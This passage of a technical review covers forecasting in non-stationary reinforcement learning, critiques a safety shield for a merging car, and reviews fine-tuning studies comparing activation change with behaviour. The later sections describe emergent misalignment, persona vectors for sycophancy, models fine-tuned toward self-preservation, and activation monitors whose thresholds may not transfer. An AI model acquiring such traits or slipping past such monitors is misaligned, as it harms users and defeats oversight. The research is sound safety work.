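2. Estimate what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode. A reward counts for more if the candidate would have been more likely to take the actions that led to it.
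3. Fit a curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the coming episodes.
4. Adjust the candidate's parameters to raise the extrapolated return, with an entropy bonus so that the policy keeps trying different actions.

With a straight line through three past returns $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the forecast for the fourth episode is

$$-\tfrac23\,y_1+\tfrac13\,y_2+\tfrac43\,y_3.$$

The first weight is negative, so a lower return in the earliest episode raises a policy's forecast. Suppose one policy would have earned 8, 7 and 6 in past episodes, and another 1, 3 and 5. Their forecasts are 5 and 7, so Prognosticator ranks the second policy higher, although it was worse in every past episode. Any average of past returns with positive weights would rank the first policy higher.

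Extrapolation amplifies noise. If the three estimates are independent and equally noisy, the variance of this forecast is seven times that of their plain average. The estimates in step 2 can also be very noisy, because the probability ratios multiply. If the candidate is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions as the policy that took them, the last reward is multiplied by 1,024.

Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic, a recommendation system whose users have seasonal tastes, and an agent chasing a moving goal. They compared it with one method that learns only from the latest episodes and another that gives all past episodes equal weight. As the environment changed faster, the performance of both methods dropped quickly, while Prognosticator's declined less. On the insulin task, though, only a version of Prognosticator with extra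 protection against noise did well.

These were the best results from 2,000 combinations of settings per algorithm and task, and the algorithm was sensitive to the size of the entropy bonus. In two of the tasks, the best possible return was unknown, so regret was measured against the best return any tested algorithm achieved. Prognosticator also assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly, which isn't true for a car in traffic that jumps between regimes.

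Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticise the extrapolation step because a curve fitted to past data may continue in the wrong direction. Their method instead uses recurring features of time, such as the day of the week. To estimate how a policy will perform next Saturday, it gives seven times the usual weight to records from past Saturdays and none to other days, then uses a regression model to correct for differences between Saturdays. On artificial data and real recommendation data, the method was substantially more accurate than earlier ones.

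A more specific feature, such as Saturdays in December, makes the past records more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and the method can't use a feature that never occurred in the past. The method also applies only to problems in which an action does not affect later situations, so it would not work for merging without further development.

### Predicting the next context

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, took the second approach. The published version of 2021 has the title *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity*, which is more precise, since the method relies on the changes having a structure. Their algorithm, LILAC, assumes that the context stays fixed during an episode and that its next value depends on the previous one. It works as follows:

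1. An encoder turns each finished episode into an embedding. Its training resembles that of the merging car's encoder, except that the embedding has to help reconstruct rewards as well as transitions.
2. A recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, learns to predict the next episode's embedding.
3. The policy receives the predicted embedding along with the state, and uses it throughout the next episode.

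The policy therefore has nothing to relearn when a familiar context returns.

The tests involved a robot arm reaching for a hidden target, a running robot with changing wind and target speed, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an agent collecting food in a two-dimensional world. With three random seeds per method, LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three standard methods. One of those, SLAC, also infers hidden information, but only from the current episode, and its returns rose and fell as the task changed. SLAC's results are fairly good evidence that LILAC's prediction helps, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

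Xie and colleagues then varied the speed of change, moving the arm's target around a circle by between 0.2 and 0.8 radians per episode. LILAC's performance was largely the same at every speed because the larger shifts were just as predictable as the smaller ones. The agent still earned somewhat less reward than it did with a fixed target, which Xie and colleagues attribute to imprecise predictions.

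*Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single embedding with separate factors for changes in the dynamics and in the rewards. The method also learns which factors can eventually affect the reward and gives the policy only those. A change in any other factor requires no adaptation, however large it is. The agent earned more reward than LILAC at every speed tested, and its lead grew with the speed.

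They also checked whether the learned factors match the real changes. When a running robot's target speed changed, the embeddings were generally further apart for targets that differed more, but not in proportion. Raising the target from 0.48 to 0.89 moved the embedding by 1.8, while the much larger increase from 0.89 to 2.06 moved it by only 2.1. For targets close together, the distances were mostly noise. The embeddings for 1.68 and 1.69 were 0.21 apart, while those for 1.65 and 1.69 were only 0.01 apart. Such a distance can distinguish a large change from a small one, but comparing it with a precise threshold would be risky.

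More recent work has moved towards agents that learn from stored data. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) studies an agent that trains under stable conditions and then faces outside influences that change over time, following patterns taken from real data. According to the paper, a drawback of earlier methods is that they often need samples from the new environment before they can adapt to it.

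### When to update and when to pause

A forecast helps little if the agent has no time to prepare for the predicted conditions. The robot in Lee and colleagues' work had to balance more policy updates against fresher observations, and they chose the training time by minimising an upper bound on dynamic regret. In a simulation, they tried five training times, from 38 to 190 policy updates per episode, and 152 updates gave about the best results.

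The practical algorithm, ProST-G, forecasts a number that determines the rewards. On three simulated robots, this number multiplied the reward for moving forward. It followed either a sine wave at one of five speeds or one of two real data series. ProST-G earned a higher average return than a similar method without a forecast in 19 of the 21 tests, and a higher average return than Prognosticator in 17. ProST-G had the advantage of observing the number, with a little noise, after each episode, whereas a car would not be told how aggressive the other drivers had been.

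These tests also show that the amount of change can be a poor predictor of reward. The total variation in the number rose almost fivefold from the slowest sine wave to the fastest, yet ProST-G's return hardly changed on one robot and increased on the other two. These returns don't show how regret changed, because the best possible return may have risen as well.

In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should sometimes pause updates to its policy. Suppose a recommendation system predicts that a user's taste will switch from one item to another, but not when. If it keeps adjusting towards the forecast, it may recommend the new item long before the user wants it.

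They divide the time between forecasts into an update phase and a pause, and derive an upper bound on regret. In a stationary environment, the bound is lowest with no pause, because more training can only help. In a changing environment, a pause lowers the part of the bound that comes from the change. This seems to be partly because the bound measures change by adding up, second by second, how far the environment has moved since the current phase began. If the environment moves by one unit per second for six seconds, the total without a pause is $0+1+2+3+4+5=15$. With three seconds of updates and a three-second pause, the count starts again halfway, and the total is $(0+1+2)+(0+1+2)=6$. The environment has changed just as much, so the decrease in the bound doesn't show that the agent has less regret.

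On two simulated robots with changing rewards, updating all the time did not necessarily give the highest average return. This is a reason to try pausing updates, but it doesn't show how long the pause should be. In a small grid world, Lee and colleagues moved the goal without warning at step 10,000. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, didn't find the new best policy in the remaining steps. A version that extrapolated its value estimates found it shortly after step 15,000. No forecast could have predicted the jump, but once the values had started to move, extrapolating them made the agent adapt faster.

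### The adaptation-feasibility ratio

Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed paper of July 2026 uses a context forecast to decide when the car should become more cautious. If $\hat\kappa_t$ is the current context embedding and $\hat\kappa_{t+10}$ the forecast for ten updates later, the adaptation demand is

$$A_t=\|\hat\kappa_{t+10}-\hat\kappa_t\|.$$

To estimate the adaptation capacity, Tomashevskiy counts a shift as a recovery if the average rate of safety violations over the next 1,000 steps stays below a tolerated level. The capacity $C$ is a quantile of the demands $A_t$ among these recoveries. If it is the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of the shifts from which the agent recovered were no larger than $C$. The feasibility ratio is $\rho_t=A_t/C$, and a ratio above 1 lowers the limit on acceptable risk:

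$$\tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\rho_t-1).$$

Suppose the capacity is 2, the normal limit $\tau_0$ is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.20. A demand of 3 gives a ratio of 1.5, and the limit falls to 0.20. An action with a predicted risk of 0.25, which the car could normally take, is now forbidden. A filter called a shield replaces it with the permitted action of lowest risk, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. The shield predicts risk from signs of a collision, the gaps to other vehicles, and the time until the car would hit something.

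When the ratio exceeds 1, the full method also subtracts a penalty from the training reward, in proportion to the excess and to the action's predicted risk. Tomashevskiy tested the reward penalty and the shield separately and together, using a DQN agent trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The traffic regime had a 50% chance of switching at each step. The table gives the share of steps that had a safety violation, with 95% confidence intervals.

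| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 |
| Penalty only | 0.056 ± 0.022 | 0.042 ± 0.027 | 0.060 ± 0.005 |
| Shield only | 0.051 ± 0.012 | **0.034 ± 0.017** | **0.031 ± 0.006** |
| Full method | **0.044 ± 0.010** | 0.054 ± 0.010 | 0.040 ± 0.003 |

The full method reduced early violations from 69 to 44 per 1,000 steps, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so it was very probably safer than the baseline. It was not clearly better than the shield alone. Its early violation rate was slightly lower, but the intervals overlap a great deal, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures. Tomashevskiy attributes this to interactions between the penalty and the shield.

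The experiment could not examine what follows a switch as closely as the column headings suggest. When regimes last two steps on average, 1,000 steps contain about 500 further switches. The first and last columns therefore differ mainly in the part of training they cover, with the last column's windows starting 3,000 steps later. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows may contain more switches and that the measures do not describe recovery from an isolated switch.

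Two rows of the table, those for the penalty alone and the shield alone, also contradict the definitions. The early rate is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, so it cannot be higher than the rate in the worst window, but in these rows it is. Either the calculation differed from the description or some of these numbers are wrong. The rows for the baseline and the full method are consistent with the definitions.

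Tomashevskiy leaves a full analysis of task performance to later work. A car that waited on the slip road forever would have few violations, so these results can't show how much the extra caution reduced the reward.

### Shift sizes among recoveries

Whether the car should be cautious depends on how likely it is to recover from a shift of the predicted size. The capacity describes only the sizes of the shifts it did recover from. These can be very different, as a comparison of two imaginary cars shows.

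| Shift size | Recoveries, both cars | Failures, car A | Chance of recovery, car A | Failures, car B | Chance of recovery, car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 600 | 6 | 99% | 6 | 99% |
| 1–2 | 300 | 3 | 99% | 300 | 50% |
| 2–3 | 90 | 1 | 99% | 810 | 10% |
| 3–4 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 190 | 5% |

Both cars recovered 1,000 times, and 900 of those recoveries followed shifts no larger than 2. Setting capacity at the 90th percentile of these shifts gives both cars a capacity of 2. Car A becomes needlessly cautious after larger shifts, since it almost always recovers. Car B drives normally after shifts between 1 and 2, even though it fails half the time. The method can't distinguish the two cars because it calculates capacity from recoveries alone.

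By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{size})=\frac{P(\text{size}\mid\text{recovery})\,P(\text{recovery})}{P(\text{size})}.$$

The quantile uses only the first factor in the numerator. An engineer could avoid the problem by using the same records to estimate the share of shifts of each size that ended in recovery, and setting the threshold at the size where that share falls below an acceptable level. If larger shifts were no harder to recover from, as for car A, the engineer would also learn that size is the wrong thing to monitor.

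The choice of quantile also matters, because a lower one makes the car cautious more often. Tomashevskiy calls the chosen quantile "conservative" in the main text and "high" in the appendix, and does not give its value. A high quantile is less cautious and would make things worse for car B.

Even the records of recovery may contain little information about individual shifts. Recovery is judged over 1,000 steps, which include about 500 other switches, so the violation rate depends mostly on those. Two shifts one step apart share 999 of these steps, so they almost always get the same classification, even if one is tiny and the other huge. The capacity is then close to a quantile of all the shifts that occurred in the safer parts of training. To measure recovery properly, the regimes would have to last longer than the recovery period.

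### The limits of a ten-step forecast

When a regime has an even chance of ending at every step, its current state soon becomes irrelevant. Suppose there are three regimes, and each switch leads to either of the other two with equal probability. If the regime stays the same with probability $p$ at each step, the probability that the regime ten steps ahead is the current one is

$$\frac13+\frac23\Big(1-\frac{3(1-p)}{2}\Big)^{10}.$$

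The table gives this probability for the five values of $p$ that Tomashevskiy tested.

| Chance of staying per step | Average length of a regime | Chance of the same regime ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 steps | 33.3% |
| 0.70 | 3.3 steps | 33.5% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 steps | 39% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 64% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 91% |

A random guess would be right 33.3% of the time, so in the main experiment the current regime is practically useless for predicting the regime ten steps later. A longer history doesn't help either, because the switching process is memoryless. Even if the three regimes followed a fixed order, knowing the current one would change the probabilities by less than 0.1 percentage points.

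If the predictor is trained to minimise squared error, its best forecast in this situation is always the average embedding over all regimes. The adaptation demand is then the distance from the current embedding to that average, so it measures how unusual the present traffic is. At higher values of $p$, the best forecast lies a fixed fraction of the way from the current embedding to the average. The demand and the capacity shrink by the same constant factor, which cancels in their ratio.

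In every row of the table, then, the ratio would be highest in the regime whose embedding is furthest from the average. If that regime is dense traffic with aggressive drivers, more caution makes sense, but the car is responding to danger it is already in. If it is an unusually empty road, the car becomes cautious when caution is least needed. The full method had fewer early violations than the baseline at all five values of $p$, with no steady trend. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

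Low forecast errors wouldn't prove that the predictor can anticipate a switch. If the encoder computes each embedding from the last 20 transitions, half of the transitions used for the embedding ten steps from now have already happened. The predictor can then do well just by continuing a moving average.

The forecast could be more useful in traffic with real patterns, such as a rush hour that builds gradually. LILAC and Prognosticator succeeded on such changes. Tomashevskiy's switching process is close to the hardest possible test for a forecast. An agent that does well on it is probably benefiting from something other than the forecast.

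### Separating the forecast from the shield

The benefit most likely comes from the shield. Every version that Tomashevskiy tested with a shield also had the forecast signal, and the baseline had neither. The experiment therefore shows that using a shield with a forecast is safer than having neither, but it doesn't show whether the forecast adds anything.

The shield is also active when the ratio is below 1. It compares every action with the normal limit $\tau_0$ and replaces those that exceed it, so it would block many dangerous actions even if the forecast never triggered a tighter limit. It also predicts risk from the same kinds of measurements, such as gaps and time to collision, that the results use to count violations, so it should be expected to reduce them.

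The version with only the reward penalty comes closer to testing the signal by itself, because the penalty applies only when the ratio exceeds 1. Its early violation rate was 0.056, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.078 that includes the baseline's 0.069. It did better than the baseline in the later windows, but a penalty for risky actions at randomly chosen times might have done the same.

Three more runs could settle the question. One would keep the shield at its normal limit throughout. Another would tighten the limit as often as the full method does, but at random times. A third would take the true future regime from the simulator, which would show how much even a perfect forecast could help. If the random version were as safe as the full method, the benefit would come from being cautious more often, and the engineer could drop the encoder and predictor.

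### Embedding distance and policy change

Even a perfect forecast of the embedding would not show how much the policy must change. Suppose the context has two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best policy merges ahead of the next lorry with probability $1/(1+e^{-4z_1})$, whatever $z_2$ is. Three moves of embedding distance 1 then require different changes in behaviour. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ requires no change, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ raises the probability of merging from 50% to 98%, and moving from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ raises it by less than two further percentage points.

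Nothing in the encoder's training would prevent this, because the embedding can vary a lot with features that affect how traffic moves but not what the car should do. In the arm-reaching task, however, the context is the target's position, and moving the target further requires a larger change in the arm's movements, so the distance may well track the policy change.

If a policy takes the context as an input, as LILAC's does, an engineer could measure the change in behaviour directly. They would run the policy on a sample of recent states, first with the current embedding and then with the forecast one, and compare the action probabilities. The difference shows how much the policy's behaviour will change. If the policy already performs well in both contexts, this is also a reasonable estimate of how much its behaviour needs to change. The measure would always be zero for Tomashevskiy's DQN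 agent, because its policy receives only the state. That agent's choices change only when it learns or when the shield overrides them.

In the context-forecasting paper of September 2026, Tomashevskiy predicts the danger directly instead of the distance. The method assumes that the context changes from one episode to the next in a learnable pattern. A network predicts the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. It learns to estimate low on purpose, so that the true clearance should rarely fall below the estimate. The car accepts a manoeuvre only if the estimate stays above a safety margin across a range of plausible contexts. According to the paper, this substantially reduced collisions, including at rates of change and on road layouts absent from training.

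A large but harmless change in traffic could easily push the feasibility ratio above 1, but it has little effect on the predicted clearance, so it need not make the car more cautious. The range of plausible contexts still depends on the forecast. Tomashevskiy sets the size of this range by conformal calibration on errors one episode ahead, then applies the same setting to forecasts ten or more episodes ahead. The range will be too narrow for those forecasts if the predicted uncertainty grows too slowly with the horizon.

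## Fine-tuning experiments comparing change inside a network with change in behaviour

After the merging car learns to handle new traffic, an engineer can run the old and new networks on the same stored traffic situations and compare their activations (representational change) or their action probabilities (behavioural change). Required adaptation depends only on the action probabilities, but activations would be useful if they helped predict how the car will behave in situations the engineer has not stored. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the total change in activations is a mediocre predictor of behaviour. Change along a well-chosen direction can be a much better predictor, but the right direction is hard to find.

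### How the output layer weights a change

Suppose the car's last hidden layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a linear output layer turns them into a score for each action:

$$\text{merge}=10h_1+3h_2,\qquad \text{wait}=-10h_1+3h_2.$$

The probability of merging depends only on the difference between the scores, which is $20h_1$.

| Activations | Distance moved | Scores (merge, wait) | Probability of merging |
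|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), before training | – | 1, −1 | 88% |
| (0.1, 5) | 5 | 16, 14 | 88% |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | −1, 1 | 12% |

The change that reverses the car's preference is 25 times smaller than the one that has no effect.

Training can also rotate all the activations and the output weights together, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as rescaling an embedding can. Researchers therefore often compare how similar the inputs look to one another in each network. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of the two networks on the same inputs, after subtracting the means. Then $XX^\top$ lists the inner products between all pairs of inputs, and

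$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

is the cosine between the two lists. It is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale.

CKA solves the rotation problem, but it doesn't account for the output layer. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently and by the same amount across inputs. If training multiplies $h_2$ by ten, CKA falls to 0.71, although no probability changes. If training reverses the sign of $h_1$ and leaves the output layer alone, the car's preference reverses in every situation, but CKA stays at 1 because the change is a reflection. Kim and colleagues' method of aligning two snapshots with a linear transformation would not detect the reversal either.

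### Nearly equal behaviour, different representations

Si and Qin's recurrent network kept its accuracy while its internal activity drifted. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked when similar behaviour guarantees similar representations. They studied models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

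where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for each possible output. Many classifiers and language models have this form, as does a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions.

For two models with exactly the same probabilities, there is a known theorem, called linear identifiability. Its proof is short.

1. Pick a reference output $y_0$. The logarithm of $p(y\mid x)/p(y_0\mid x)$ is $f(x)\cdot(g(y)-g(y_0))$.
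2. If two models give the same probabilities, they agree on this number for every $y$.
3. For an embedding of $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ outputs whose difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix $L$. With $L'$ for the other model, step 2 gives $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$.
4. Since $L$ has an inverse, $f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$. One embedding is a linear transformation of the other.

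Step 3 needs at least $M+1$ outputs. A language model such as GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer dimensions. The merging car doesn't meet it, because it has only three actions and a final embedding of 32 numbers. Only two directions in that embedding affect the car's choice, so the embedding can change by any amount in the other 30 without changing the car's behaviour.

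Even with enough outputs, the theorem does not extend to models that behave almost identically as measured by KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing two image classifiers. In one, every label has a vector of length $\rho$ pointing in its own direction, and each image's embedding lies closest to the vector for its label. To make the other, they shuffle the label vectors and move each cluster of images with its label, keeping the angle between each image and its label the same. Trucks might lie between cars and ships in one classifier, and between cars and horses in the other. For a suitable shuffle, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

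As $\rho$ grows, both classifiers assign nearly all probability to the same labels, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero even though the embeddings do not change. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for embeddings that are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

The classifiers differ in how they divide the probability left over for wrong labels. Suppose one gives a picture of a truck probabilities of 0.9998 for truck, 0.00019 for ship and 0.00001 for horse, and the other swaps the values for ship and horse. The KL divergence between them is 0.0005, because KL weights each label's difference in log-probability by that label's probability. But the log-probabilities of ship and horse each differ by 2.9, and the geometry of the embedding depends on log-probabilities.

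A distance that does guarantee similar representations therefore has to compare log-probabilities without this weighting. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest of several terms, of which a typical one is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}.$$

Here $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$, which keeps a model with more extreme log-probabilities from dominating. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. With $M = 1{,}000$ dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.0005, and trained networks are unlikely to be that close.

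They also found shuffled clusters in real networks. Two training runs of one classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs gave the trucks different neighbours, as in the construction. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but behaved differently, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them. In synthetic tests, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing network, so it is much less likely to rearrange clusters than a fresh training run. The theorem shows only what is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how strongly changes in activations correlate with changes in behaviour in practice.

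### Which kind of change predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues, whose lemma gives $-\ln p$ as the smallest policy change that makes success certain, also looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting. Forgetting is a harmful side effect of adapting to a new task, and does not measure how much adaptation the task required.

They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were equally accurate. In some runs, reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. In others, supervised fine-tuning taught fixed labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Varying the learning rate and the length of training gave about 500 networks per method.

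The researchers measured how far each network had moved from the original and fitted a quadratic curve to predict its forgetting on clothing from that distance. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. Forward KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over images of digits, where $\pi_0$ is the original network and $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one.

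| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Output probabilities, reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, straight-line (L2) distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, L1 and L2 distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The straight-line distance between output probabilities is also a measure of behaviour, but it predicted forgetting no better than activations did. The choice of distance therefore mattered as much as whether it was applied to behaviour or representations.

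One possible reason is that the straight-line distance stops growing. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20%, and fine-tuning teaches it to always answer 0. As the probability of each of the other four labels falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the straight-line distance from the original rises only from 0.890 to 0.894, while forward KL rises from 3.9 to 5.8. If the network keeps forgetting during this phase, only forward KL, of the two measures, can reflect it.

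Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether a smaller KL change reduces forgetting or is only correlated with it. For each image, they calculated which correct labels would need the smallest KL change and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. These networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning, so choosing a policy closer to the original did reduce forgetting.

Rounding alone can make weight changes misleading. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse.

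### Weaker results in language models

The $R^2$ for forward KL fell to 0.71 in language models with 3 billion parameters trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

The researchers also ran the original and fine-tuned models on random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared their representations using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both methods had taught the new task about equally well. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning also forgot more. Comparing two training methods does not show how closely internal change tracks forgetting, but it suggests that activations can carry a useful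 signal with a suitable measure.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. They compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's answers. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variance in forgetting. The table gives some of their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

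| New task | Training method | Forward KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

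Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the least forgetting for both models on all three listed tasks, as the KL explanation predicts. Of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, however, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six cases.

KL values also cannot be compared across tasks. One model forgot almost nothing with a KL of 34.9 on arithmetic puzzles, but lost 14 points with a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge. This may be partly because KL is summed over the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to have larger values. The correlation of 0.52 pools the tasks, so it probably understates how strongly KL correlates with forgetting within each one.

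The more basic problem is that Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task but forgetting on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses KL on the old task. In the simplest case, with a single answer and a reward between 0 and 1, a KL of $D$ on the old inputs limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{D/2}$. A KL of 0.02 therefore allows a loss of at most 0.1. A small KL on the new inputs gives this protection only if the old and new data are similar enough. For example, a car trained further in dense traffic might drive almost as before there but very differently on an empty road.

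In practice, people measure KL on the new task because the old tasks of a large model are too numerous to list. This makes the measure easy to compute but also means it can fail. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented news articles with and without a KL penalty. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a mathematics score fell from 37 to 24 without the penalty and to 36 with it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an instruction-following score fell from 85 to 68 without the penalty and to 65 with it.

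*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nonetheless assumes the link between KL and forgetting in a proof about another training method. Given the exceptions, its conclusion about forgetting may hold for some tasks but not others.

### Change along a chosen direction

Another way to use activations is to measure only their change along one direction. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used such directions, which they called persona vectors, to detect and alter traits such as sycophancy in language models.

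Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the method to altruism in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 50 moral dilemmas, with instructions to answer either altruistically or selfishly, and subtracted the average activations of the selfish answers from those of the altruistic ones. The difference is a vector $v$, and the inner product $h\cdot v$ gives a score for any new activation $h$.

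Across different instructions in six economic games, the score rose and fell with how altruistic the model's answers were. Adding multiples of $v$ to the activations while the model was answering raised the amount it chose to give another player, out of \$100, from an average of \$15 to as much as \$55.

Subtracting the vector worked less well. Moderate amounts made the model slightly more selfish, but larger amounts raised its offers in two games. The model's default answers also scored about the same as its deliberately selfish ones. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

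A vector can also capture a model's wording better than its actions. A similar vector for forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but it made the model send less money in a game about trusting a player who had broken a promise. An agent's actions matter most, so an engineer should check a vector against actions as well as ratings of text.

These experiments did not change the weights, but Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested chosen directions during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran identical text through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and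 once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the chosen directions from the activations throughout training, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the chosen directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

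This is strong evidence that a few directions can matter far more than the rest, at least in the one model Nadaf studied. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so it may have blocked learning from this kind of data in general. Removing the tendency after training was harder, since three ways of editing the weights left it in place.

Change along a relevant direction can be a very small part of the total change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured the cosine between a model's overall activation change and a persona direction. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. The cosine was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. The persona direction therefore accounted for at most about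 3% of the squared length of the change, so a measure of total change would almost entirely reflect change in other directions.

With full fine-tuning, the cosine was −0.10. The sign of the reading for the same direction can therefore depend on the training method, so an alarm threshold set for one method may not work for another.

The direction of an activation change also does not show how much behaviour changes. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the direction stayed almost the same as the LoRA rank rose from 4 to 128, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.94 between successive settings, but misaligned behaviour increased with the rank. Comparing only cosines ignores the length of the activation change, which may determine how much behaviour changes.

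### Twenty-four models with a shared drift

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) examined whether the directions in which fine-tuning shifts a model's activations match the changes in its behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned 24 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each to show a different trait, such as self-preservation or honesty and humility. They ran every copy on the same 50 neutral prompts and averaged the change in its activations at a late layer.

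About 52% of each change's length lay along a direction that all 24 changes shared. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine, from 0.09 to 0.84, so no two models moved in opposite directions.

Drift shared across traits can make opposite traits look similar. If one trait moves the activations by $(1,\,0.8)$ and its opposite moves them by $(1,\,-0.8)$, the cosine is 0.22, although the parts specific to each trait point in exactly opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues therefore subtracted the shared part. After the subtraction, traits that a statistical analysis of behaviour had placed at opposite ends, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, still pointed no further apart than random pairs ($p=0.68$). Of six groups of traits that tended to change together in behaviour, only one, related to empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

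The test for opposites was fairly weak because caring about humans and acquiring resources are different traits, and a model could have both. A stronger test would use the same questions to train one copy to be more caring and another to be less caring. Neutral prompts may also fail to bring out a trait. Even so, the result agrees with Sun and Zhang's suggestion that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions.

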